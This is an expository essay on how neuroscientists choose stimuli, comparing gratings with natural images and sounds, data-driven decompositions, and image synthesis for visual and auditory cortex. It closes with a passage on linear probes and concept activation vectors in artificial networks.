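Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, studied how V1 cells respond when a monkey looks around a scene. They simulated the path of a monkey's eyes over a photograph and made a film of the patches that would pass through one cell's receptive field. Two macaques watched these films while holding their gaze still. The researchers recorded 61 cells and varied the patch's diameter from one to four times that of the receptive field.

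They measured how selective each cell was with a statistic called sparseness. If *r*ᵢ is the average response to frame *i* of a film with *n* frames, sparseness is

$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \left(\sum r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}$$

For a film of four frames, responses of 10, 10, 10 and 10 give a sparseness of 0 per cent, responses of 20, 20, 0 and 0 give 67 per cent, and responses of 40, 0, 0 and 0 give 100 per cent.

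Average sparseness was 41 per cent when the film just filled the receptive field and 62 per cent when it was four times as wide. Different cells' responses also became less alike. So stimulating the area around the receptive field, which conventional stimuli often left blank, makes V1 cells considerably more selective. But when Vinje and Gallant tested 22 cells with rapidly changing gratings one and two times the receptive field's diameter, sparseness did not differ significantly from that with natural films. The discovery depended more on the size of the stimulus than on its content, and researchers could in principle have made it with gratings.

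The content mattered more for predicting a cell's responses. In a separate study of three cells, Vinje and Gallant fitted the energy model to responses to films of this kind. Correlations between predicted and recorded responses included 0.41 and 0.59, which correspond to 17 and 35 per cent of the variance. David, Vinje and Gallant (2004), in *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, then estimated each cell's receptive field in two ways, fitting one model to responses to natural films and another to responses to a sequence of gratings. They used both models to predict responses to a new film. On average the model from films predicted more than twice as accurately, and it did better in over three-quarters of the cells. The two receptive field estimates differed mainly in what inhibited the cell.

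This result could arise even if the cells followed the same rule throughout. Suppose a cell's response is always *x*², where *x* is the contrast of some pattern. A straight line fitted to its responses has a slope of 1 for contrasts between 0 and 1, but a slope of 3 for contrasts between 1 and 2. The slopes, which play the role of receptive fields in this example, differ because a straight line is the wrong model of the cell.

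A cell can also adapt to the stimulus. Correlations in natural scenes can bias estimates of receptive fields, so *Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex* uses a method designed to avoid that bias. The researchers compared the responses of cells in the cat's V1 to natural scenes and to noise with the same brightness and contrast. They concluded that the cells' filters change over 40 seconds to many minutes. If so, even a perfect description of a cell's responses to noise might be wrong once the animal looks at something else.

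### A texture that separates two areas

V2 is the area of the visual cortex that receives much of V1's output. Researchers long struggled to say what it adds, because V2 cells have larger receptive fields but otherwise respond to bars and gratings much as V1 cells do. In 2013 Jeremy Freeman and colleagues found a stimulus that distinguishes the two areas.

The researchers started with photographs of textures. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* (Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) describes the method. A computer passes each photograph through filters that imitate V1 cells and measures the correlations between the filters' outputs at different positions, orientations and scales. It then adjusts random noise until it has the same correlations. The result looks like a new sample of the same material. For comparison, the computer also makes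 an image with the same power spectrum but shifts its components randomly, which destroys most of the structure.

Freeman and colleagues recorded from about a hundred cells each in V1 and V2 while showing 15 families of these textures. On average, V1 cells fired equally to the textures and the matching noise, while V2 cells tended to fire more to the textures. Because each pair of images had the same spectrum, V2's stronger response had to come from the textures' higher-order structure. Comparing a photograph with a grating could not have shown this, since the two differ in almost every way.

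Ziemba and colleagues recorded from 42 V2 cells to test how the effect depends on image size. Their index, the difference between the two firing rates divided by their sum, averaged 0.08 when the images matched the receptive field in size and 0.18 for the largest images. An index of 0.18 corresponds to a firing rate 44 per cent higher for the texture. That probably overstates the typical effect, because the researchers chose for each cell the texture families that had produced a strong difference in a first test.

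The origin of the preference is less clear. *Primate V2 Receptive Fields Derived from Anatomically Identified Large-Scale V1 Inputs* notes that Freeman's team saw the preference from the start of the V2 response, which suggests that V2 cells get it by combining signals from V1. The paper's simulated V2 cells, which only add up weighted V1 inputs, also show the preference. But Ziemba and colleagues found that the preference for large textures took time to develop, so signals from neighbouring cells or later areas may also contribute.

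### What is natural for a mouse?

The largest test of mixed stimuli is the Allen Institute's survey of mouse visual cortex, which Saskia de Vries and colleagues published in 2020. They recorded calcium signals from nearly 60,000 cells in six visual areas of 243 mice while the mice viewed gratings, small spots, 118 natural photographs and film clips. According to Technology Networks, the standard models described only about one cell in ten. That share depends on how good a fit the researchers required and on how well calcium signals follow spikes, but a different criterion would be unlikely to raise it to a large majority.

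Natural stimuli didn't solve the problem of unresponsive cells either. When de Vries and colleagues grouped cells by which stimuli they responded to reliably, the largest group responded reliably to none. These cells may have a function other than vision, or the experiment may not have included the right stimulus. The film clips came from *Touch of Evil*, a 1958 Orson Welles thriller that looks very different from what a mouse normally sees.

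*Flow stimuli reveal ecologically appropriate responses in mouse visual cortex* (Dyballa, Hoseini et al., 2018) used stimuli modelled on what a mouse sees when it runs through grass. These "flows" are fields of dots or short dotted lines that drift across the screen with slight random variations. They are simpler than a film of grass, so the experimenters could control their direction, contrast and spatial frequency.

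Mice see well enough to catch crickets, but tests with gratings had suggested that their vision is very poor. Experimenters commonly used gratings of 0.04 cycles per degree, in which each pair of light and dark stripes spans 25 degrees (about fifty times the width of the full moon). Few cells responded to gratings finer than 0.5 cycles per degree. Dyballa and colleagues found cells that responded to flows whose strongest component was as fine as 1.6 cycles per degree, and many of these cells were sharply tuned to direction or orientation.

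The researchers recorded 1,026 cells in six mice, of which 29 per cent responded to nothing they showed. The others divided as follows:

| Cells that responded best to | With coarse gratings included (%) | Only gratings and flows of similar fineness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gratings | 26 | 7 |
| Flows | 28 | 50 |
| Both about equally | 45 | 43 |

A quarter of the responsive cells still preferred gratings when the set included coarse ones, so earlier experimenters had not been studying a rare type, but they had missed how most cells respond to fine detail. Price and Gavornik contrast responses at about 1.5 cycles per degree with an acuity of about 0.5 measured with gratings. A limit measured with gratings is therefore a poor guide to which patterns will make a cell fire. This doesn't mean that a mouse can make out stripes three times finer than anyone thought, because a field of dots contains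 a range of frequencies and a grating ideally has only one.

### Maps of meaning

Human volunteers can watch films or listen to stories for hours while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records the whole brain. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a very large number of neurons.

Alexander Huth, Gallant and two colleagues (2012) scanned five people during two hours of film clips. They labelled the objects and actions in every second of film, which gave 1,705 categories once they had added general ones such as "animal". For each voxel they then fitted an encoding model:

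$$r_t = w_1 \varphi_1(s_t) + w_2 \varphi_2(s_t) + \dots + w_m \varphi_m(s_t) + e_t$$

Here *r* is the voxel's response at time *t*, *s* is what the film showed shortly before, and each φ is a feature, such as whether a dog was on the screen. Fitting chooses the weights *w*, and *e* is the part of the response the model does not predict. Most earlier studies had compared a few categories, such as faces and houses. Huth and colleagues found that related categories activated neighbouring parts of the brain, forming smooth gradients across much of the cortex. These gradients were similar from person to person.

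In 2016 Huth and colleagues did the same for language. Seven people listened to more than two hours of stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*, and the researchers represented each word by how often it occurs near each of 985 common words. The maps covered much of the cortex in both halves of the brain and showed regions that responded to words about topics such as people, places and numbers.

These studies reduced one kind of streetlight problem, because nobody had to decide in advance to test "dog" against "car". But the researchers still chose every φ in the equation, so the choice moved from the stimulus to the analysis. If a voxel responds to eye contact and nobody has labelled eye contact, the model will assign the weight to "person", and the map will show a person voxel. Models of single cells also depend on the researcher's choices. *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*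 compares models that weight the pixels of a natural film directly with models that first transform the film into a form the cell may respond to more linearly, and a researcher has to choose the transformation.

This is still an improvement, because a choice in the analysis is easier to reverse than a choice of stimuli. Anyone who later thinks of eye contact can label the old films and fit the model again. No reanalysis of responses to gratings could reveal a cell's preference for curved edges. The unexplained part of the response, *e*, can also show that the features are incomplete, if a voxel responds the same way each time the film is repeated but the model fails to predict that response.

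Reanalysis can settle only some questions, because features are correlated in ordinary scenes. Suppose feature set A explains 30 per cent of a voxel's variance, B explains 28 per cent, and both together explain 34. Then only A explains 6 per cent, only B explains 4 per cent, and either could explain the other 24. Mark Lescroart, Dustin Stansbury and Gallant encountered this problem in 2015, when they showed people 1,386 photographs of scenes. They tested three explanations for activity in brain areas that respond to scenes: the strength of gratings in the image, the distance to objects, and the categories of the objects. All three predicted the responses, but they largely explained the same variance. Open landscapes, for example, tend to differ from rooms in all three respects.

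### The argument of 2005

In December 2005 *Nature Neuroscience* published two opposing essays on these methods. Gidon Felsen and Yang Dan argued in *A natural approach to studying vision* that natural stimuli are vital for understanding how the brain handles real tasks. Nicole Rust and Anthony Movshon replied in *In praise of artifice* that exploring a cell mainly with natural images is too difficult to be useful. They wanted researchers to build models with carefully designed artificial stimuli and then test the models with natural images.

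The two sides disagreed about method. Both wanted a model that could predict responses to natural scenes, and Dan and Rust had both coauthored the review with Carandini and others that set this test.

Felsen and Dan had good evidence that natural stimuli evoke responses that simpler ones do not. For example, complex cells detect oriented edges better in natural images than in random ones, a result that Pigarev and Levichkina (2016) call striking in *Absolute Depth Sensitivity in Cat Primary Visual Cortex under Natural Viewing Conditions*. Later work strengthened their case by finding a preference for texture in V2, which even careful tests with gratings would have had little chance of revealing. But researchers found that preference, like the response of mouse V1 to fine flows, with constructed stimuli. These experiments therefore show that gratings are not enough, but not that researchers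 need photographs or films.

Rust and Movshon's best argument was that the variables in natural images are correlated, as they are in arm movements. The three explanations of scene areas support this argument, and the evidence came from a laboratory that had championed natural stimuli. Statistical methods can correct for simple correlations, such as those in the power spectrum, if the stimuli vary enough, but they can't separate two features that almost never occur apart in the recordings. To separate those, a researcher has to find or make unusual images, which are by definition less natural.

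The objection is less damaging if a model is meant only to predict responses to ordinary scenes, because it may not matter which of two features the model uses as long as they keep occurring together. The choice matters a great deal, though, for identifying what the cell responds to. The natural-film model of David and colleagues can therefore predict better than the grating model without establishing what drives the cells.

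Researchers have combined the two approaches. Movshon himself co-wrote both V2 studies, which compared textures that had natural statistics with closely matched controls. Pigarev and Levichkina made the viewing conditions more natural but kept the gratings. They sat four cats on a trolley that rolled slowly towards a large striped screen, while the cats moved their eyes freely in a room they knew. A cell tuned to the width of the stripes should respond most at half the distance when the stripes are half as wide, because the stripes then look the same size to the cat. A cell tuned to distance should respond most at the same distance for both widths. About 20 per cent of the cells kept the same preferred distance. Natural scenery would have made the two kinds of cell hard to tell apart, and the experimenters could not have found the cells tuned to distance if they had kept the cat at a fixed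 distance.

### Victor's case for common ground

In a special issue of the *Journal of Vision* on the choice between natural and artificial stimuli, Victor wrote that the gap between the two looks wide mainly because scientists don't yet understand natural images well enough. Sine waves are convenient because their mathematical properties are known. Natural images should have useful mathematical properties too, because physical processes produce them, as the forest argument for the 1/*f*² spectrum shows.

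Victor asks readers to imagine a scientist who knows only polynomials and has to describe a weight bouncing on a spring. The solution would look like an awkward list of numbers, but the scientist could still work out from the law of motion that the movement repeats, even without a formula for it. The solutions became standard tools once mathematicians named them sine and cosine. Victor hopes that something similar will happen with natural images. He cites work that captured a wide range of naturalistic textures with as few as 16 variables, far fewer than the number of pixels would suggest.

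This view is speculative, as he says, because a texture has roughly the same statistics everywhere, unlike a street or a face. The 16 variables for textures may therefore be a poor guide to how many a whole scene needs. Some evidence from mice supports his view, however. In *Encoding manifolds constructed from grating responses organize responses to natural scenes*, Dyballa, Field and colleagues arranged cells on a map so that those with similar responses to gratings lay close together, and found that the map also organised their responses to natural scenes. Gratings can therefore reveal which cells behave alike, even where they poorly predict how a cell will respond to natural scenes.

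Victor also doubts that a stimulus has to be strictly natural to be useful, because animals can make sense of things they have never seen. Some computer-generated images that no animal would encounter in nature make cells deep in the visual system respond more strongly than photographs do.

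## Do data-driven methods find what nobody thought to test?

Neuroscientists have two main ways to study what a brain responds to without deciding beforehand which properties to test. They can show many varied stimuli and look for recurring patterns in the responses, or they can search for the stimulus that makes a particular cell fire most, changing the picture step by step based on the cell's responses. Both methods have mostly found properties that researchers already knew about, with a few surprises.

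Nancy Kanwisher, a neuroscientist at MIT, had a personal reason to try the first approach. In the 1990s she found a region of human visual cortex that responds selectively to faces, and she and others later found regions for places, bodies and words. According to MIT, researchers discovered most of these areas by looking for them. So the areas might be famous because they are special in the brain, or only because somebody thought to test those categories.

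### Sorting voxels without naming categories

Vul, Lashkari and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Data-driven functional clustering reveals dominance of face, place, and body selectivity*, a study Kanwisher co-wrote. They scanned 11 people looking at 69 pictures of animals, bodies, cars, faces, scenes, shoes, tools, trees and vases. Each voxel had a list of 69 responses, and an algorithm sorted the voxels into ten groups with similar lists. The algorithm had no information about the picture categories or the voxels' locations in the brain. Even if each response could only be high or low, there would be 2^69 possible lists, or about 6 × 10^20.

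Seven of the ten groups were more consistent across people than chance would explain. The three most consistent responded mainly to bodies, faces and places. Three others resembled groups from the back of the brain, where early visual processing happens. The remaining group responded strongly to bodies and animals but weakly to faces and trees, so neither "animate objects" nor "living things" describes it. Vul and colleagues did not name it.

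This is good evidence that selectivity for faces, places and bodies was not an artefact of grouping the pictures in advance. "Dominance" is harder to justify, because the ranking measures consistency between people, not size. The groups for those three categories made up only about 19 per cent of the sorted voxels on average, while the unnamed group alone made up 17 per cent.

Vul and colleagues also warned that they had still chosen the stimuli, so they could not know about responses to things they had left out. Their nine categories did not include food.

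### How to split a table into components

Sorting puts each voxel in one group, although a voxel contains hundreds of thousands of neurons that may respond to different things. The US National Science Foundation explains that larger populations of neurons in a voxel can mask the response of a small one. Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott therefore treated each voxel as a mixture in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition* (2015).

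They played 165 everyday sounds, such as a flushing toilet, a guitar and a man speaking, to ten people. They put the responses into a table *D* with 165 rows, one per sound, and 11,065 columns, one per voxel. Then, as in the factorisation of the microprocessor, they approximated it as the product of two smaller tables:

$$D \approx RW$$

Each column of *R* is a component, a list of 165 responses that might come from one population of neurons. Each column of *W* gives the amount of each component in one voxel. With six components, about 67,000 numbers replace 1.8 million.

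An invented example with two components and four sounds shows why this can help:

| Sound | Component A | Component B | Voxel 1: all A | Voxel 2: 0.8 A + 0.2 B | Voxel 3: half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man speaking | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Pop song | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6.4 | 7 |
| Guitar | 0 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Dog barking | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 | 1 |

The researcher has only the last three columns. Voxel 2 responds four times as strongly to speaking as to the guitar, so anyone who examined it alone would call it a speech voxel and overlook the music population inside it. No voxel responds only to music, but the mixtures together contain enough information to recover B.

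They don't determine B uniquely, however. For any invertible table *M*,

$$RW = (RM)(M^{-1}W)$$

so a different set of components fits the data exactly as well. In the example, A + B and A − B would do. Voxel 2 is 0.5 (A + B) + 0.3 (A − B), which comes to the same 0.8 A + 0.2 B. A researcher who got these components would report one population for speech and music together, and the quality of the fit would give her no reason to doubt it.

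Choosing among components that fit the data equally well requires a further assumption. Norman-Haignere and colleagues assumed that the real neural populations have weights across the voxels that are far from bell-shaped. Mixtures of populations should then look more bell-shaped, because a sum of independent quantities has a distribution closer to a bell curve than its parts have. The total of several dice, for example, has a distribution closer to a bell curve than the score of a single die. The researchers therefore looked for the components whose weights departed most from a bell curve. Two algorithms that used this idea in different ways gave very similar answers. The assumption is about statistics, not speech or music, but the result still depends on it.

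They settled on six components because six explained more than 80 per cent of the repeatable variance and predicted held-out data best. Further components mostly captured scanner noise. They worked out what the components were only after choosing how many to keep. One followed low frequencies, another high frequencies, a third rapid changes in sound, and a fourth pitch. To interpret the other two, they used sound categories from an online survey. The fifth component responded to speech, and as strongly to foreign languages as to English, although all the listeners were native English speakers. The sixth responded to music. Of the 30 sounds that drove it most, survey respondents had classed 28 as music, and the other two were wind chimes and a ringtone.

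### Was music really a discovery?

Researchers had been testing the brain's response to music for years before 2015, so the idea was not new. The decomposition added a way to separate music from speech and other sounds. Selectivity for music was weak in the raw voxels, as in voxel 2 of the example, and would have been easy to dismiss in the ordinary analysis.

Norman-Haignere, Feather and colleagues (2022) tested the component again in *A neural population selective for song in human auditory cortex*, using electrodes inside patients' skulls, which avoid the blurring of fMRI. They again found separate responses to speech and music. They also found a neural population that responded to singing but not to speech or instrumental music, so the six components found in 2015 were not a complete list, even for people listening to everyday sounds.

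*Speech and music recruit frequency-specific distributed and overlapping cortical networks* seems to conflict with that finding. It reports recordings from 18 patients, and in the high-frequency activity, most regions had a shared response to speech and music in every patient tested there. But the analysis counted a region as selective only if all of a patient's responding sites in it preferred the same kind of sound, so a region with one site for music and one for speech counted as shared. The result is therefore strong evidence against whole regions devoted to music, but weak evidence against a music population mixed in with others. Josh McDermott, who helped to lead the 2015 study, himself told Medical Xpress (2015) that it would be inappropriate to call the area the seat of music in the brain.

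### The food component

Ten years after the study with 69 pictures, Kanwisher's laboratory tried again with thousands. In *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022) decomposed responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of brain scans from eight people who each viewed up to 10,000 photographs. They required all responses and weights to be zero or positive, another way to choose among the possible solutions. The analysis recovered components for faces, places, bodies and words, and an unexpected one for food.

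Two other groups reported food selectivity at about the same time, using different analyses. Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024) point out in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex* that all three papers used the Natural Scenes Dataset, so the findings are not fully independent. If food was correlated with something else in those photographs, all three groups would have made the same mistake.

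People often appear in photographs with food, so a "food" response might really be a response to faces or hands. *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex* (2023) reports much the same leading patterns after photographs containing human faces or bodies were removed. It also reports food selectivity with pictures of food alone. Khosla and colleagues had already repeated their own result in BOLD5000, a different set of scans whose food pictures mostly show only food.

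Colour is harder to rule out as an explanation. Ian Pennock and colleagues, the third group, found that the food-selective areas overlapped with areas already known to prefer coloured images. Food tends to be warmer and brighter in colour than its surroundings, so earlier researchers may have been seeing a food response when they tested colour, or the reverse. Greyscale pictures can help to separate the two, and the 2023 study found food selectivity with those as well, so colour may contribute but can't be the whole explanation. The areas might also respond to food because people pick it up and handle it, and a picture of an apple on its own can't rule that out.

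There is good evidence for a response that is stronger to food than to most other things, but it is less certain that "food" is the best name for it. Some earlier studies had tested food, and the 2023 study discusses why they may have failed to find the same selectivity. As with music, the data-driven analysis gave researchers a reason to reconsider a possibility that weaker methods had missed.

### Searching for the stimulus a cell prefers

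Decomposition can only reveal responses to stimuli that somebody has already presented, while a search can move beyond its starting set. An experimenter studying our 45-degree cell could make small changes to the bar and keep whichever version excites the cell more. She may end up with the curved edge that makes it fire 80 times a second, even if she never thought of testing one.

In 2019 Carlos Ponce and colleagues made pictures with an image generator, an artificial network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They used it because changing pixels at random would take far too long, since almost every change turns a picture into speckle. They showed a monkey a first batch of pictures while recording from its inferotemporal cortex. A program kept the lists whose pictures had produced the strongest responses, combined parts of them, added small random changes, and generated the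 next batch. This cycle repeated for many generations, and no person decided along the way what the pictures should contain.

Ponce and colleagues ran 46 such experiments in six monkeys. In 25 of them, the strongest response to the generated pictures was significantly higher than the strongest response to the comparison photographs. Parts of some generated pictures looked like faces or bodies, and one picture reminded the researchers of one of the monkeys' caretakers in a surgical mask.

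Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo reached a similar goal in the same year with a model in place of the generator. They recorded V4 responses to ordinary pictures and fitted an artificial network to predict them. Once they had a function *f* that predicted a response from an image *x*, a computer could improve the image by repeating

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\, \nabla f(x)$$

where the gradient ∇*f* gives the direction of change in the pixels that would raise the predicted response fastest, and η is a small step size. Thousands of steps take no time from the monkey. The researchers then showed the finished images to the animal to see whether the prediction was right. About 68 per cent of the recording sites responded more strongly than they had to any of 640 more ordinary images, typically by about 39 per cent.

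The second recording makes this convincing, because a search for high predictions will also find the model's mistakes. Bashivan and colleagues' model predicted responses to the synthetic images much less accurately than responses to ordinary ones. Victor cites later work that found substantial discrepancies between real V4 cells and such models on synthesised images, and he regards these images as unusually good tests of a model for that reason.

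Edgar Walker and colleagues, also in 2019, applied the loop to mouse V1. They trained a network on responses to about 5,000 photographs, synthesised the image that each model cell responded to most, and showed it to the real cell on a later day. The standard description of V1 predicts that this image would be a Gabor, a small patch of grating that fades out at its edges. Many of the images instead had corners, checks or more irregular patterns, and the cells responded more strongly to them than to the best-fitting Gabors. Researchers using bars and gratings had thus found a real property of these cells but, in many cases, not the stimulus that the cells respond to most. As with the Allen Institute's survey, the result may not hold in monkeys.

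### More than one peak, and the other end of the scale

A search like this finds one effective stimulus, but there may be others. If the 45-degree cell also fired 90 times a second to a red spot, a search that climbed from a bar to a curve could stop at 80 and never reach the spot. Starting the search from several different pictures helps, but it can't guarantee finding every peak.

The larger worry is that a cell's preferred image describes very little of what the cell does. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) summarises work in monkeys by Katrin Franke and others on what the paper calls dual-feature selectivity. Many V1 and V4 cells fire at a fairly high rate even without a preferred stimulus, so they can signal by firing less as well as more. Franke's group found that particular features suppress such a cell, and that these differ from the features that excite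 it. Two cells that both prefer a curved edge would look identical to anyone who searched only for the image that excites each cell most, even if stripes suppressed one and dots suppressed the other.

Experimenters had known about suppression since Kuffler's work on the retina. But in higher visual areas, they had little chance of finding which complex pattern suppressed a cell until they could use a model to screen a huge number of pictures.

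A cell's strongest responses don't fully describe its tuning, as face cells in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex show. Researchers named these cells for what they respond to best and then studied them mostly with faces. Kasper Vinken and colleagues (2023) analysed the cells' responses to hundreds of pictures of objects without faces. The pattern of a cell's weak and moderate responses to these objects predicted how strongly it would prefer faces. These responses also contained information about the cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not. Simple properties such as colour and roundness couldn't account for the relation, but an artificial network trained to recognise objects in general could.

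Vinken and colleagues concluded that these cells respond to visual properties that all objects share to some extent, and that faces happen to have in the right combination. The cells may still be important for recognising faces. But the correct finding that faces drive a cell most discouraged researchers from presenting the stimuli that would have explained why. Searching for the image that drives a cell most would not have corrected this mistake either, because the search would have ended with something like a face.

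### Describing cells in words

Experimenters still have to interpret synthesised images. According to Victor, many of these images have features that people recognise as naturalistic but cannot name. In a study published in May 2026, Lad and colleagues tried to generate verbal descriptions automatically for 438 V1 cells and 205 V4 cells in macaques.

The researchers began with a "digital twin" of each cell, a network fitted to the cell's responses to natural images. Each twin predicted responses to 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train vision networks. The researchers then took the 15 photographs with the highest predictions and the 15 with the lowest. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google language model that also accepts images, had written a detailed caption for each photograph. It then read the captions for one cell and summarised what they had in common. One V4 cell,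 for example, seemed to prefer a glossy, round, eye-like shape.

To check a description, the researchers had Gemini turn it into 15 prompts for an image generator, then used the twin to predict how the cell would respond to the generated images. They let a program rotate, shift and resize each image slightly to get the most extreme prediction, and did the same to randomly chosen photographs for comparison.

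| Area | Predicted response to the best image, compared with 1.2 million photographs | Cells reaching it with images made from the description (%) | Cells reaching it with random photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 | Top 5 per cent | 96.1 | 8.8 |
| V4 | Top 1 per cent | 84.4 | 0.0 |
| V4 | Bottom 5 per cent | 97.6 | 13.3 |
| V1 | Top 5 per cent | 96.1 | 8.1 |
| V1 | Top 1 per cent | 80.6 | 0.7 |
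| V1 | Bottom 5 per cent | 56.6 | 23.5 |

(The rows for the bottom 5 per cent leave out about a fifth of the cells, which fire too sparsely for suppression to be informative.)

The gap between the two columns shows that the descriptions contain information about the modelled cells. But the threshold is generous. Five per cent of 1.2 million is 60,000 photographs, so an image can pass while being far less effective than the 15 that the description came from. Also, no monkey saw the generated images. Lad and colleagues point to earlier work in which animals' responses confirmed the predictions of similar models, but they agree that a direct test is the essential next step.

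The descriptions for V1 mentioned oriented edges, the fineness of stripes, and whether a feature was lighter or darker than its background. Those for V4 mentioned combinations of shape, colour and texture. Lad and colleagues say that none of these are "qualitatively new tuning properties". They consider it a success that the system rediscovered orientation tuning, because nobody had told it that V1 cells are tuned to orientation.

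### Does this vindicate the older experiments?

Data-driven methods have partly confirmed what researchers found with hand-picked stimuli. Experiments with noise had already shown that orientation tuning was not an artefact of using bars, and the V4 descriptions based on recordings made with photographs suggest that curvature tuning was not an artefact of using curved shapes. The fMRI results for faces and places support the same conclusion. Researchers who picked stimuli by hand did not, on the whole, report properties that the cells lack.

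It is much weaker evidence that they missed nothing. Lad and colleagues kept only cells whose responses the twin predicted well, which were 84 per cent of the recorded V1 cells but just 52 per cent of those in V4. A cell with an unfamiliar kind of tuning might be hard to predict, and so be among the V4 cells they left out. The V1 recordings used greyscale images, so descriptions based on them could not have revealed a cell like the ones Hubel thought might respond to red lines but not white ones. The images were also still, so the study did not test responses to motion.

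The claim that orientation came back unprompted also needs some qualification, because the instructions asked Gemini to describe the placement, size, orientation and colours of whatever excited the cell. They did not say which orientation to report, or that orientation would matter more in V1, so the difference between V1 and V4 is a real result. But Gemini was less likely to report a property that was missing from both the instructions and the ordinary vocabulary of captions. The check also could not have confirmed a preferred orientation, because the program rotated every image through a full circle to find the best angle.

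The low score for suppression in V1 may reflect what the descriptions leave out. Images made from them suppressed only 57 per cent of the cells to the required level, though natural photographs found using the twin did so for every cell. Lad and colleagues suggest that language may be too coarse for these features, that a single description may not cover the many ways to silence a cell, or that the image generator may draw the features badly. In all three cases, the cells would be selective in ways that the method fails to express.

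### What researchers still choose

The collection of images matters most, because it limits everything that follows. The food researchers had no food-specific hypothesis before they explored the data, as Inverse's *Is that a piece of cake?* quotes them saying. But the photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset all came from COCO, a collection that Microsoft researchers and others built around 80 kinds of everyday object. Ten of the 80 are foods, including pizza, broccoli and cake, and none are musical instruments or insects. COCO's builders had therefore already chosen to include food, for reasons unconnected with the brain, and an equally strong response to insects would have been much harder to find.

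The photographs are also less varied than their number suggests. Ken Shirakawa and colleagues, in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2025), mapped them by content and found that they fall into a limited number of clusters. The test pictures came from the same clusters as the training pictures. Methods that had seemed able to reconstruct what a person was seeing did worse on a dataset whose training and test categories did not overlap. Their paper is about reconstruction, but clustering is also a problem for decomposition. If nearly all the food pictures are close-ups of plates on tables, the responses contain little information that could separate food from plates.

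One remedy is to choose pictures by a rule. Watson, Andrews and Hartley (2017), in *A data driven approach to understanding the organization of high-level visual cortex*, described more than 100,000 scenes by the orientation, fineness and position of their visual detail, and had an algorithm pick groups of similar scenes. The groups did not correspond to familiar categories like beaches or kitchens, yet each produced a distinct pattern of response in a brain area known for responding to places. An experimenter who used only named categories would have had no reason to form these groups, although Watson and colleagues still had to choose the three properties used to describe the scenes.

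Another approach is to start from a broader list. THINGS contains 26,107 images of 1,854 kinds of object, taken from a systematic search through English nouns. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* uses 66 dimensions derived from people's judgments of which objects are alike, instead of labels a researcher thought up. This approach could reveal a response to insects, but not to anything that lacks a noun or that people ignore when they compare objects.

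Image generators are limited by the photographs they learned from. Ponce's generator learned from ImageNet, so its 4,096 numbers cover the kinds of shapes and textures found there, and the image a cell responds to most strongly may lie outside that range. Almost every stage of the study by Lad and colleagues depended on ImageNet or on models whose training data overlapped with it, and they warn that the stages may agree partly for that reason. The random photographs passed through the same twin and mostly failed, so shared training is not the whole explanation. It remains unknown whether the descriptions would hold for drawings or scientific images.

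The number of components is a smaller problem, because a researcher can easily try several. When Vul and colleagues asked for 15, 20 or 25 groups instead of 10, the extra groups mostly came from splitting large groups that had no clear preference. At 25, the group for bodies and animals also split in two. We can therefore safely conclude that there are distinct responses to faces and places, but the total number of kinds of response depends on how many groups the researcher asks for.

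Labels are harder to check by rerunning the analysis, because a person has to recognise what the top stimuli have in common. Nobody could do this for one group in Vul's data, so it remained unnamed. When researchers do have a name in mind, they still have to test it against alternatives, and for this they return to stimuli made for the purpose. *Neural responses to natural and model-matched stimuli reveal distinct computations* (2018) reports such a test for the six sound components. The experimenters synthesised a version of each natural sound that matched its frequency content and how quickly it varied. If those properties explained the "music" response, the synthetic version of a song should have produced it too, but the response was much weaker. The speech component also responded much more weakly to synthetic versions of speech, while primary auditory cortex responded nearly the same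 to natural and synthetic sounds.

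## Does probing an artificial network with chosen concepts repeat the problem?

Like the neuroscientists who tested faces and places, researchers who probe artificial networks start from categories picked by hand. What they can miss depends on where in the calculation they use those categories.

### How the methods use a concept

A linear probe usually turns its weighted sum of activations into a probability with the logistic function:

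$$P(\text{concept} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

With two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and *b* = −1, a picture with activations of 3 and 1 gives a total of 4 and a probability of 98 per cent. A picture with activations of 0 and 1 gives −2 and 12 per cent. Training looks for the weights that make this error as small as possible:

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1 - y_i)\ln(1 - p_i)\,\big]$$

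Here *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability for example *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if somebody labelled the example "dog" and 0 if not. Only the labels *y* specify the concept. If a researcher replaced the dog labels with labels for "outdoors", training on the same activations would produce an outdoors probe. Researchers can learn something when a dog probe fails, but the probe cannot identify a property that nobody labelled.

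To test whether a concept also affects what the network does, Been Kim and colleagues proposed a method based on concept activation vectors in 2018. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. She collects pictures of stripes and some random pictures, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The classifier's weights form an arrow *v* that points towards stripes. For each zebra picture *x*, she calculates whether a small step along the arrow would raise the network's zebra score *z*, and she reports the share of pictures for which it would:

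$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of zebra pictures with } \nabla z(h(x)) \cdot v > 0}{\text{number of zebra pictures}}$$

If the step raises the zebra score for 180 of 200 pictures, the result is 90 per cent. That figure measures only the effect of stripes, so a network that relies on the shape of the mane could get the same result.

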